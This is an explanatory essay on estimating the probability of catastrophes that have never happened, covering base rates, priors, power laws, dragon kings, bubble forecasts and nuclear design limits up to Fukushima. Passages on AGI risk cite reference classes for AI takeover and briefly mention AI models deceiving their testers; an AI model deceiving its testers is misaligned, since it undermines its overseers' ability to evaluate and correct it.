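# Reasoning About Catastrophes That Have Never Happened

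## What a record without a catastrophe can tell us

People who estimate risks usually begin by counting. An insurer pricing a fire policy divides the number of houses that burned last year by the total number of houses. The result is a base rate, which is how often a kind of event occurred in a defined set of past cases. That set is called the reference class, and choosing it takes judgement because the insurer must decide which houses are comparable to the one being insured.

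Some catastrophes have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. No two countries have fought a war with large nuclear arsenals on both sides, no engineered pathogen has killed a tenth of humanity, and humans have not died out. Engineers, military planners, insurers, bank regulators and climate scientists have to judge events like these, and each field has developed ways to do so.

We usually learn about a danger by studying past cases, which is impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened. When a bridge falls, investigators find out why, and engineers build the next one differently. This works because the loss is limited and somebody survives to read the findings. If the first occurrence kills the people who would have learned from it, or destroys the institutions they would have learned through, every useful precaution has to be in place before there is a case to study.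 Small probabilities also matter more when the possible loss is so large. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of ways in which artificial intelligence could end civilisation, gives the standard formula, in which expected loss equals the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. When that average loss is eight billion lives, a tenfold error in the probability changes the expected loss by an enormous number of lives.

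An event that has never occurred and an event that nobody has recorded look identical in a table. Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, counted the wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters that killed a large share of the people then alive, and found that their rate seemed to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Famines jumped with the rest, although better technology should have made them rarer, so he suspects that older disasters are missing from the lists. Further back there are no lists. The Toba catastrophe, possibly the work of a supervolcano, may have cut the human population by 97%, and no one wrote it down. (Only survivors can keep records at all, though Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that this biases estimates made from them.)

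Some dangers are also missing from the analyst's list. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a six-sided die. A player has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The hidden faces are known unknowns, because the player knows they exist but not what is on them, and can work out that between one and four of the six faces have a star. An unknown unknown is a possible cause or outcome that the analyst has not thought of and so has given no probability, like the die landing on an edge.

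### Zero events in n years

Take a hazard with an unknown annual probability p, the same every year, and suppose that one year's outcome has no influence on the next. The chance of one quiet year is 1 − p, and the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long quiet run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

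(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) stated the rule for samples larger than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a disaster can rule out, at the 95% level, only risks above about 3% per operation. Likewise, 100 years without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks above about 3% (2.95% without the approximation).

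The bound is only an upper limit, so the true probability could be anywhere below it. A hazard with a 1 in 200 chance of occurring each year has about a 61% chance of not occurring in a century. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that even 1,000 trials at that probability produce no event in roughly 0.7% of cases, so an observed frequency of zero never proves a probability of zero. The rule also gives the length of record needed to support a claim of safety. Supporting a claim that an annual risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 event-free years, and no human institution has a record that long. The Space Shuttle's run of successful flights before the loss of Challenger was far too short to support the confidence that managers drew from it.

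Someone who wants a single best estimate has to add something to the record, namely a prior: a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before any data came in. The convenient family is the beta distribution, with two parameters a and b. After n quiet years the average value of p becomes

a / (a + b + n)

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This corresponds to a = b = 1 and gives his rule of succession, 1/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior, named after the British scientist Harold Jeffreys, sets a = b = 1/2, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives an estimate of 1/(2n + 2).

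Both priors assume from the start that the event is possible. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) reconstruct in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. He assigned a probability of one half to the event being impossible and applied Laplace's prior only to the other half. After n years without the event, the chance that it is possible at all is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that it happens next year if it is possible is also 1/(n + 2). The overall chance that it happens next year is the product of the two, 1/(n + 2)².

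| Method | What it adds to the record | Formula | Annual chance after 100 quiet years | Chance of at least one event in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | A 95% confidence level | 3/n | At most 3% | At most 95% |
| Laplace | All values of p equally likely | 1/(n + 2) | 0.98% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | Extra weight near 0 and 1 | 1/(2n + 2) | 0.50% | 29% |
| Haldane | Even odds that the event is impossible | 1/(n + 2)² | 0.01% | 0.5% |

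The same century without a catastrophe can give a 1 in 2 chance of disaster in the next century or a 1 in 200 chance, depending on the prior. For an event that would kill everyone, Laplace's figure means an expected 78 million deaths a year and Haldane's fewer than 800,000. The figures differ because, with no events to count, the numerator in the formula is a, which comes entirely from the prior, while the record supplies only n.

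Which prior is reasonable depends on the kind of claim. Haldane had general laws in mind, and his rule suits something like Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), which has passed every check so far and may well be true. Applied to a hazard, the rule gives 99% confidence after a hundred years without a disaster that the disaster cannot happen, which looks rash for a danger that people created recently. Laplace's rule gives too little confidence when background knowledge is good. In 1847 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan calculated that, after 100 confirming cases, the rule puts the odds at 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all agreeing, which he called "at variance with all our notions". He explained that we rarely reason from the count alone, and that other knowledge can raise our confidence well above what the count supports.

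Laplace's rule is also sensitive to how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. *A Natural Law of Succession* sets out the general form, in which an outcome that has not appeared in n observations gets probability 1/(n + k), where k is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, catastrophe or none, a century without a catastrophe gives a probability of 1/102 for the next year. If the analyst splits "catastrophe" into ten named kinds, each gets 1/111, and the total rises to 9%, even though the actual danger has not changed.

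The rule of three has a similar difficulty. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives a simple correction for bounding k different unseen events at once, which replaces 3/n with ln(k/0.05)/n. For 20 kinds of catastrophe and 100 years, the ceiling for each rises from 3% to 6%. But an analyst facing unknown unknowns does not know k. For that case, I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised an estimate while working on the Enigma cipher. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 8 of 100 recorded accidents were each the only one of their type, about 8% of future accidents should be new types. This is one of the few ways to estimate the chance of a surprise, but it needs a record with many events, and the surprises it measures are of the same general sort as those events.

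All of this arithmetic depends on the two conditions given at the start of the derivation, independent events and a constant probability. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, states the same two. Catastrophic risks often meet neither. The years since 1945 without a nuclear war were not independent, since the same governments, arsenals and alliances carried over from one year to the next. If a century contains only ten independent stretches, n is 10 and the exact upper bound is 26% per stretch. If the technology behind the hazard is ten years old, the ninety years before it existed provide no evidence about it, and the bound is 26% a year.

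### What to count

When a type of catastrophe has never happened, an analyst can widen the reference class until it contains some events. Steinhardt, for example, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and picked out the events that killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade. He found 11 since 1500, a base rate of about 2% a year. For events that kill 10%, he estimates 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. This estimate relies on the trend linking frequency to death toll, so it is partly an extrapolation.

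Steinhardt's caveats show how much the estimated rate depends on the choice of reference class and what the count is divided by. Catastrophes became much rarer after about 1950, so a class that starts there would give a lower rate. Time may also be the wrong thing to divide by. World economic output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so if catastrophes keep pace with growth, each decade now should bring many more of them than a decade did in the Middle Ages, though Steinhardt doubts this on the data he has. He also tried a second class, the extinction of species. The fossil record suggests about one extinction per species per million years. At that rate, about 4% of mammal species would have disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but about 34% did, most of them probably because of humans. Species that have just met a far more capable one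 are therefore a different reference class from species in general, with an extinction rate almost ten times as high.

That second class bears on a current dispute about the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI with broad abilities greater than people's. Nobody has a base rate for this risk. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected the reference classes to which AGI's arrival might belong and worked out what each implies. Cases of species that met a newly capable rival suggest a 6.7% chance of human extinction over fifty years, on his weighted average. Known threats such as asteroids, supernovae and biological attack suggest a 0.005% chance over the same period, more than a thousand times lower.

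Even a single reference class can give very different estimates, depending on how it is defined and counted. About half of large-animal species died out shortly after humans arrived. But the other seven great ape species caused no such extinctions, so the average rate across all eight is 6%. Across 450 primate species, it is 0.1%. Freitas-Groff also applies the Jeffreys estimate to past inventions that an observer could reasonably have feared would end humanity, though none did. Counting broad categories of invention, of which his formula implies about ten, gives a 4.5% chance of extinction within ten years of the next one, while counting individual inventions, of which there are about ninety, gives 0.5%.

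Taking everything together, Freitas-Groff puts the prior for extinction by 2070 somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. For the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control, his range is 5% to 60%. Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can pick the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff partly agrees but thinks the exercise is still useful, because it shows which comparisons a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That seems right. For example, anyone who puts the risk at one in six is relying heavily on what humans did to other animals, and can then explain why AGI would resemble humans in that respect.

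### Whether quiet evidence can settle the number

A spread that wide would be tolerable if new evidence narrowed it, but a 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that for some catastrophes new evidence will not do so. The essay calls a probability canonical if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical in this sense, but according to the essay, the chance that AI destroys humanity is not.

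The argument uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds between two theories by the likelihood ratio, a measure of how much better one theory predicted the evidence than the other did. Suppose one theory holds that AI development ends in disaster and another holds that institutions will adapt in time. Both theories predicted that the years so far would look much as they did, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the evidence barely changes anyone's odds. The author calls this evidential screening.

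This logic predates the dispute about AI. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, retell a version from the philosopher Karl Popper. Suppose observers who all work in Raleigh want to know whether all swans are white or whether all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. However many white swans they see, the ranking of the two theories will not change. Economists have a related idea called partial identification, which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes as the study of what data leave open even when the sample grows without limit.

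When the data do not settle the question, people's conclusions depend on their priors, and according to the essay, those priors depend on the language in which they frame the problem. A common formal rule halves a theory's prior for each extra bit needed to state it, but a theory that is short in one camp's concepts may be long in the other's. An advantage of ten bits multiplies the odds by about 1,000. Suppose the alarming theories put the chance of disaster at 90% and the reassuring ones at 1%. A camp whose concepts favour the alarming theories by ten bits ends up at about 90% overall, and a camp with the opposite bias at about 1%, even though both have averaged over all the theories.

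New evidence can even push the camps apart. If an AI model finds a large number of unknown software flaws, one side sees capabilities outrunning control and the other sees a warning that will prompt regulators to act. The author models the gap between the camps as a random walk. If they start ten equal steps apart and a quarter of observations widen the gap, they need about 20 observations to meet. If 45% widen it, they need about 100, and at half or more they have no tendency to converge.

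An agreed and measurable mechanism can make up for a missing precedent. Asteroids are a fair test of this, because the record there is also nearly empty. No one has seen a ten-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth, yet astronomers can track such bodies, compute their orbits and say which will come close, and each night's observations bear on the probability of an impact. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), which Freitas-Groff tabulates, put the chance of such an impact a hundred times lower for this century than for an average one. (The table labels both figures as yearly, but they make better sense per century: 1 in 1.5 million a year would mean an impact about every 1.5 million years, and the one linked to the end of the dinosaurs was 66 million years ago.) Craters also provide evidence, but they aren't essential. If the inhabitants of a planet that nothing had ever struck saw a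 body the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they would be foolish to call their chances unknowable.

The essay's title is broader than its argument supports. An event's being unprecedented is not enough to make its probability non-canonical. The theories must also differ on the mechanism but make the same predictions about everything observable before the disaster, and this second condition is an assumption that has to be checked case by case. That assumption fails for any hazard already present at a steady rate. If one theory puts the risk at 3% a year and another at 0.01%, a century without a catastrophe shifts the odds about twentyfold towards the lower figure. Screening applies when a theory places all the danger later, past some threshold nobody has crossed. Even then, rival theories of AI usually differ about something that can be observed sooner, such as whether models under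 test will deceive their testers.

The essay's second objection is to how the event is defined. Many writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite stretch of history can establish that a loss is permanent. The objection is correct for that definition, but a definition like Steinhardt's, in which a given share of people die within ten years, avoids the problem.

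Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. He proposes asking each expert for three numbers that sum to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An estimate of 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. A minister who heard only "25%" could not tell whether the expert claimed to know a good deal or almost nothing.

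The essay's own remedy is for rival camps to agree, before looking, on some observable step that must come before the catastrophe and on what seeing it would mean. That takes the analyst beyond the empty record, to other kinds of evidence:

- smaller events of the same type, whose frequency analysts can extend towards sizes nobody has seen (with great care where the distribution has a fat tail, so that very large events are far likelier than a bell curve would allow);
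- failures of components, since pumps, valves and switches break often enough to count even in a plant that has never had a serious accident;
- precursors, which contain some of the steps leading to a catastrophe but not all of them;
- theory, which has sometimes identified a hazard before it harmed anyone;
- scenarios, which people construct to look for causes that nobody has yet put on a list.

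## Extrapolating from small events to the largest ones

In an average year the Earth has about 150 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, 10 to 15 of magnitude 7 or more, and one of magnitude 8 or more (Li, Sornette and colleagues, 2024, *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*). Each step up the scale cuts the number by a factor of 10 to 15. A seismologist who had never recorded a magnitude 9 could continue the series and expect one every 10 to 15 years. There have been five since 1900, or about one every 25 years, so the estimate would be off by roughly a factor of two, which is very good for an event outside the data.

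Seismologists call this pattern the Gutenberg–Richter law. In terms of energy it is a power law, in which the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (x/x_min)^(−α)

Here x_min is the size above which the law holds, and the exponent α sets how quickly large events become rare. With α = 1, doubling the size halves the frequency, whether the step is from 10 deaths to 20 or from 10 million to 20 million. A bell curve falls off much faster. A value six standard deviations above the average is more than a million times rarer than one three standard deviations above it. Power laws are the standard example of a fat tail.

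Suppose a record lists accidents that killed at least ten people, and an analyst wants to know what share of such accidents will kill at least 10,000, a thousand times as many. If the tail exponent α is 1, the answer is 1 in 1,000. If α is 1.5, it is about 1 in 32,000. The analyst has to estimate α from the record, with a standard error of roughly α/√n for n accidents. With 30 accidents and an estimate of 1.25, the 95% range for α is about 0.8 to 1.7, so the share could be anywhere from 1 in 250 to 1 in 126,000. With 100 accidents and the same estimate, the range for α shrinks to about 1.0 to 1.5, but the highest and lowest values for the share still differ by a factor of about 30.

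The exponent α also determines how much of the total harm comes from the largest events. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of the recorded events tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. Sornette's *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* lists exponents of about 3 for daily stock returns, 0.7 for the number of victims of identity theft, 2/3 for earthquakes and 0.4 for the intensity of wars.

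An exponent of 2/3 cannot hold for earthquakes of every size. It implies that a record a hundred times as long would show ten times as much earthquake energy per year, and eventually a rupture longer than the Earth's circumference. The curve must therefore bend downwards at some size. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) compares straight and bending power laws and reports that even large datasets seldom show where the bend is. The two differ clearly only at sizes where there are hardly any observations.

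### Fitting only the tail

Extreme value theory lets an analyst fit the largest events without assuming a power law in advance. The analyst picks a high threshold u, sets aside everything below it, and studies the amount y by which each remaining event exceeds it. In the 1970s the statisticians August Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands proved that, for a very wide class of distributions, these excesses approach a single family as the threshold rises. This is the generalised Pareto distribution:

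P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ determines the type of tail. A positive ξ gives a power law with α = 1/ξ. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, and a negative ξ means there is a largest possible event.

For losses above a threshold of $10 million, with σ = $5 million, the chance that a loss exceeds $100 million is 1% if ξ is 0.5, about 1 in 2,000 if ξ is 0.2, and about 1 in 66 million if ξ is 0. If ξ is −0.1, no loss can exceed $60 million. Several of these values may fit a few dozen losses about equally well. Raising the threshold brings the fit closer to the theorem's conditions but leaves fewer events to fit, and lowering it includes ordinary events that may follow another pattern.

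All such extrapolation assumes that events beyond the data come from the same process as the events in it, and that the tail already has its final shape at the threshold. Engineers make the same assumptions when they set flood and tsunami design levels from short records. The theorem provides no way to test these assumptions, but very large events occasionally do. Sornette and Ouillon report that the eruptions of Tambora in 1815 (150 cubic kilometres of material) and Toba about 73,000 years ago (2,800 cubic kilometres) both fall on the line extrapolated from smaller eruptions.

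### Taleb's black swan

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, attacked confidence in forecasts of rare events. He defines a black swan by three properties. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to it. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people invent explanations that make it look predictable.

Taleb claims that nobody can predict such events, and that estimates get worse as events get rarer because there are fewer cases to learn from. The accident example supports the second claim. He advises limiting exposure instead. An investor who has no idea how likely a crash is can still work out how much it would cost, and then borrow less, hold reserves or cap the worst loss. This advice is sound, but it is less useful to a government that can afford only one of two precautions, because choosing between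 them requires at least a rough idea of which danger is more likely.

His definition gives an odd result when some people expected the event. In October 2007 Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, told a hedge-fund conference in Stockholm that a bubble in Chinese shares would end early in 2008. The fund managers said this was impossible because the Chinese government would not allow a slump before the Beijing Olympics. The index fell 20% in about a month, and over the following six months it lost more than 65%.

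According to Taleb, whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. In his example, a butcher feeds a turkey for a thousand days and then kills it, which surprises the turkey but not the butcher. The fall in Chinese shares was likewise a black swan for the fund managers but not for Sornette. Taleb himself refused to call the Covid-19 pandemic a black swan because people had warned of a pandemic. An organisation that calls its disaster a black swan has therefore shown only that it was surprised, not that the surprise was unavoidable.

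Sornette and Ouillon call the black swan view dangerous because it "promotes an attitude of irresponsibility". On that view, catastrophes are pure surprises, so nobody is to blame for them. This is a fair criticism of how people use the term, but it is less fair to Taleb, who holds people responsible for how much they stand to lose.

### Sornette's dragon king

Sornette agrees that extreme events are much commoner than a bell curve implies, but he thinks that some of them are predictable. He takes the black swan to be an event at the far end of a power law, where a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop, and nothing marks it out beforehand. (Taleb calls extremes that a power law allows for "grey swans", so the two men partly talk past each other.)

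A dragon king must be much larger than the distribution fitted to the other events would allow, and it must come from a mechanism that acts weakly or not at all on those events. It is called a "king" because a monarch's fortune can be far larger than those of his subjects, and a "dragon" because its different origin makes it a different kind of animal.

Sornette's example is a stock market crash. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, so the chance on any trading day is about 1 in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, or about once in four million years. Yet markets have had many crashes of that size in recent decades. Daily falls aren't independent, because falling prices make more people sell.

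Sornette therefore measures drawdowns, the whole loss from a peak to the next trough. He and his colleague Anders Johansen found that a single curve fitted about 99% of them, but the most extreme were 10 to 100 times more frequent than that curve predicted.

One mechanism he proposes is positive feedback, in which a change causes more of itself. A metal bar under a constant pull F shows how this can lead to a sudden end. As its cross-section S shrinks, the stress F/S rises, and the bar thins faster:

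dS/dt = −(F/S)^n

The solution is proportional to (t_c − t)^(1/(n+1)), which reaches zero at a definite time t_c. The bar breaks then, even though the pull has not increased. An engineer who measures the thinning can estimate t_c beforehand. Bank runs have a similar feedback, since each withdrawal frightens other depositors.

Another mechanism is a phase transition, an abrupt change in how a whole system behaves when some condition passes a critical value. Faults and nerve cells build up tension, release it and pass some on to their neighbours. When the links between them are weak, the releases come in all sizes and follow a power law, but when the links are strong, many parts can release their tension at once.

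Ivan Osorio and colleagues, including Sornette, tested this in rats with a drug that causes seizures by strengthening the excitation between nerve cells. In nine rats on a low dose, seizure energies followed a power law. The 19 rats on the highest tolerable dose also had a cluster of very large seizures, more than the power law predicts. This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect.

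An event with its own mechanism may still come without warning. Sornette and Ouillon accept that some dragon kings may occur at random times, in which case a forecaster could give only their average rate. They expect warning signs when large events build up from smaller ones. One such sign is slower recovery from disturbances, which climate scientists also look for near tipping points.

### Testing for outliers

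A statistician tests a suspected dragon king by assuming that it comes from the same distribution as the other events and calculating the probability that chance alone would produce an event at least that large. This probability is the p-value. A wide gap between the largest event and the second largest is only weak evidence of a dragon king, because power laws often produce such gaps. Under a power law with tail exponent α, the probability that the largest event is more than r times the size of the second is r^(−α). A gap of more than tenfold therefore appears in one sample out of ten when α = 1, and in about one out of five when α = 2/3, the exponent for earthquakes.

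Several outliers in one sample can hide one another or make an ordinary event look abnormal. Newer tests divide the size of a suspected outlier by the sum of the smaller events, leaving other suspected outliers out of the sum. But Wheatley and Sornette (2015) found in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* that such tests are highly sensitive to whether the analyst has chosen the right distribution for the ordinary events.

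Joanna Janczura and Rafał Weron, whose work Sornette and Ouillon review, found that whether the largest events look like outliers depends on which data are fitted. When they fitted a power law to their full set of insurance claims from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004, the two largest were outliers. When they fitted only the largest 1% to 10%, there were no outliers, even among the claims from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center. Falls in the Nasdaq showed the same pattern.

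Sornette and Ouillon reply that the large falls still follow a different curve from the small ones, which suggests a different mechanism. That is possible, but extreme value theory leaves out the small events because their distribution need not have the same shape as the tail. Establishing that a fall is a dragon king therefore requires separate evidence of the mechanism.

Sornette and Ouillon's survey covers many fields, and the results vary a good deal:

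| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Breaking of materials | The final rupture releases far more energy than any earlier crack |
| Seizures in rats | Outliers at high drug doses, none at low doses |
| City sizes | London, Paris, Moscow and St Petersburg stand out, but no German city does |
| Electricity prices | Outliers in Australia, almost none in Germany |
| Hurricanes | A distinct physical mechanism, but no bump in the distribution of rain events |
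| Landslides, wildfires, volcanic eruptions | The largest events fit the power law |
| Market falls, insurance claims | The answer depends on which events the analyst fits |
| Floods | Open |
| Earthquakes | No irrefutable case |

The best evidence for dragon kings comes from laboratories, where researchers can break many samples and vary the conditions. Li and colleagues also list nuclear accidents among the reported cases. But an ordinary large flood can easily be mistaken for a dragon king. One study added two older floods, one of them more than 1,200 years old, to 42 years of measurements on the Colorado River. These looked like outliers, but the largest flood in a thousand years should be far bigger than the largest in 42.

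### Earthquakes

Earthquakes matter most to the argument, because a separate mechanism for the largest ones might make them predictable. An older version of this idea, that each segment of a fault breaks repeatedly in "characteristic" earthquakes of about the same size, has done badly in tests. An earthquake that seismologists expected at Parkfield in California came in 2004, more than ten years after the end of their 95% range. Near Tohoku in Japan, hazard calculations based on the idea made a magnitude 9 earthquake seem essentially impossible, but one struck in 2011.

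Sornette and Ouillon conceded in 2012 that there was no irrefutable evidence of dragon kings among earthquakes. The newest test is *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings* (Li and Sornette, 2025), which examines two earthquakes in China. In 1975, after a swarm of smaller shocks, the authorities evacuated Haicheng before the main one. Seventeen months later, Tangshan received no official warning before an earthquake killed nearly 240,000 people.

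Earlier studies drew the boundary around a fault by judgement, which can create or remove an outlier. Li and Sornette drew it from a density map of past earthquakes. They then simulated 10,000 catalogues that obeyed the Gutenberg–Richter law and counted how often the largest event stood out as much as the real one. Compared with the earthquakes before it, the Haicheng earthquake had a p-value between 0.003 and 0.01. Adding later earthquakes raised this to as much as 0.09. The p-values for the Tangshan earthquake were between 0.02 and 0.05.

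These results are suggestive, but the records before both main shocks are short, especially at Tangshan, and Li and Sornette warn that this may bias the comparison. They also chose two earthquakes already famous for their size, which makes small p-values less surprising. Neither reached magnitude 8, the usual threshold for a "great" earthquake. Tohoku and the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake did, but Li and Sornette skipped the step that defines the boundary for these two and present the low p-values only as a reason for further tests, so nobody has yet confirmed a great earthquake as a dragon king.

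### Forecasting the end of a bubble

Sornette's group has put its ideas to the hardest use in financial markets, where it tries to forecast when bubbles will end. Its tool is the log-periodic power law:

ln P(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos[ω ln(t_c − t) + φ]

P is the price, and t_c is the most likely time for the bubble to end, whether in a crash, a plateau or a slow decline. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) sets out the argument about risk behind the first two terms. Investors will hold an asset that might crash only if its price rises fast enough to compensate them for the risk. If h(t) is the chance of a crash per unit of time and κ is the share of the price that a crash would wipe out, the price must grow at a rate of κh(t). The model assumes that imitation among traders makes h(t) rise in proportion to (t_c − t)^(m−1), with m between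 0 and 1. Adding up this growth over time gives A + B(t_c − t)^m, where B is negative, and the price climbs more and more steeply as t_c approaches.

The cosine adds waves that get shorter as t_c approaches. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) interprets them as traders' swings between optimism and scepticism. C sets the height of the waves, ω their frequency and φ their starting point. The full formula has seven parameters to estimate from one noisy price series.

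The group can point to several successes besides the Chinese one. In January 1999 Sornette and Johansen forecast that Japan's Nikkei index would rise by 50% that year, and it rose by 49%. In June 2008 the group forecast an end to the surge in oil prices, which peaked on 3 July. A year later it gave 17 to 27 July 2009 as the most likely period for a stock market crash in Shanghai. The index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value within the month.

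A forecasting record means little if it leaves out the failures. In November 2009, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues therefore began publishing only digital fingerprints of their forecasts, which fixed the contents without revealing them. They promised to release every forecast later, right or wrong. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) describes the design and the first four results. Brazilian shares and gold changed course within the forecast periods, a European corporate bond index had done so just before the forecast, and cotton showed no clear change.

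That is two out of four, but the group acknowledged that it had not defined success beforehand, and it counted a "change of regime" as a success rather than requiring a crash. Gold counted as a success because it dipped after its peak in December 2009, but by 2011 it had risen by more than half from that peak.

Critics had raised doubts much earlier. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues objected that there was no convincing theory for treating crashes as critical points, and very few crashes on which to test the idea. They knew of two forecasts published in advance, one right and one wrong. The economist James Feigenbaum found that the waves before one crash were no longer statistically significant once he left out the last year of prices. Sornette and Johansen replied in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that a forecast so far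 ahead was unwarranted, and that one failure was not enough to reject the model. Feigenbaum complained in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* that nobody else could test the method because its inventors kept the details secret.

The most damaging criticism is that estimates of t_c are imprecise. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, showed that large changes in t_c, with small adjustments to the other parameters, barely affect how well the curve fits. They then generated artificial prices from the formula, adding noise like that in Hong Kong before the 1987 crash. This favoured the model, because the prices really did follow its formula. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the estimate settled on the right date about 60 trading days ahead. But a real market can be observed only once, and in a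 single run the standard error was about half the time remaining. With 60 days to go, the 95% range ran from the current day to 120 days ahead.

*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* also checked a claim that all five bubbles the model had found in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 came before well-known crashes. It defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks and found 12 of them. Only two of the five bubbles preceded one, so the model gave three false alarms and missed ten crashes. The paper then fitted the model's curve to the run-up to 11 crashes in Hong Kong. In seven cases, the fitted values were within the ranges the model's inventors had specified.

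Researchers still use the model. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies it to the Tehran stock exchange, including a crash in 2020, and *Are cryptocurrencies real financial bubbles?* (2026) applies it to cryptocurrencies. But a good fit to past prices does not answer Brée and colleagues' objection, because many values of t_c fit almost equally well. Only forecasts sealed in advance, along with a definition of success, could answer it. Crashes like those of 1987, 2000 and 2008 come once or twice a decade at most, so a reliable test of such forecasts on the largest crashes would take longer than an academic career. For that reason, Sornette and colleagues chose to forecast smaller turning points.

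## Design limits set from short historical records

To set the height of a sea wall, engineers must turn an uncertain estimate of extreme events into a single number. The design basis of a facility is the set of conditions it has to withstand with its safety equipment still working, such as a flood of a given depth or an earthquake of a given strength. A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than these conditions, or of a different kind.

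Engineers often express the choice as a return period, the average interval between events of at least a given size. A 1,000-year flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and two can happen in the same decade. For a return period of T years the annual probability is 1/T, so the earlier formula for the chance of n quiet years in a row becomes

(1 − 1/T)^n ≈ e^(−n/T)

A 100-year record has about a 90% chance of containing no 1,000-year event, and a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4% chance of experiencing one. Most engineers who design for a 1,000-year flood have no such flood in their data, and most never learn whether they estimated its height correctly.

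A 4% chance is high for a nuclear plant, where the usual target is an event with a return period of about 10,000 years. A plant designed to that target has a 0.4% chance of a worse flood in 40 years, but among 60 such plants at independent sites, the chance of at least one worse flood is about 21%. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix E*, engineers design US plants for the most severe natural events that have happened, or are estimated to have happened, in the last 10,000 years. No tide gauge has run for that long, so the estimates must come from geology or from a curve fitted to the tail of a much shorter record.

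In the 1960s engineers used a cruder method. They took the largest earthquake in a region's records, raised its magnitude, and assumed it would strike as close to the site as possible. Studies in the 1990s found that these design earthquakes had return periods of between 1,000 and 100,000 years, with a median of 10,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that the designers of the plant's first reactors, on Japan's Pacific coast, used the historical records without adding these margins.

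### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi on land that originally stood 30 to 35 metres above the sea. It lowered the ground to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4, mainly because pumping seawater up to a higher plant would have cost more, and put the seawater pumps at 4 metres. It set the design tsunami height at 3.1 metres, the level that a tide gauge 50 kilometres away had recorded after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. That was still the licensed figure in March 2011, although TEPCO had by then calculated several others.

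| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height above port datum | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | Adopted as the design basis |
| 2002 | Japanese engineers' standard method | 5.7 m | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2008 | Large earthquake directly offshore | Up to 15.7 m | Sought a review of the assumptions |
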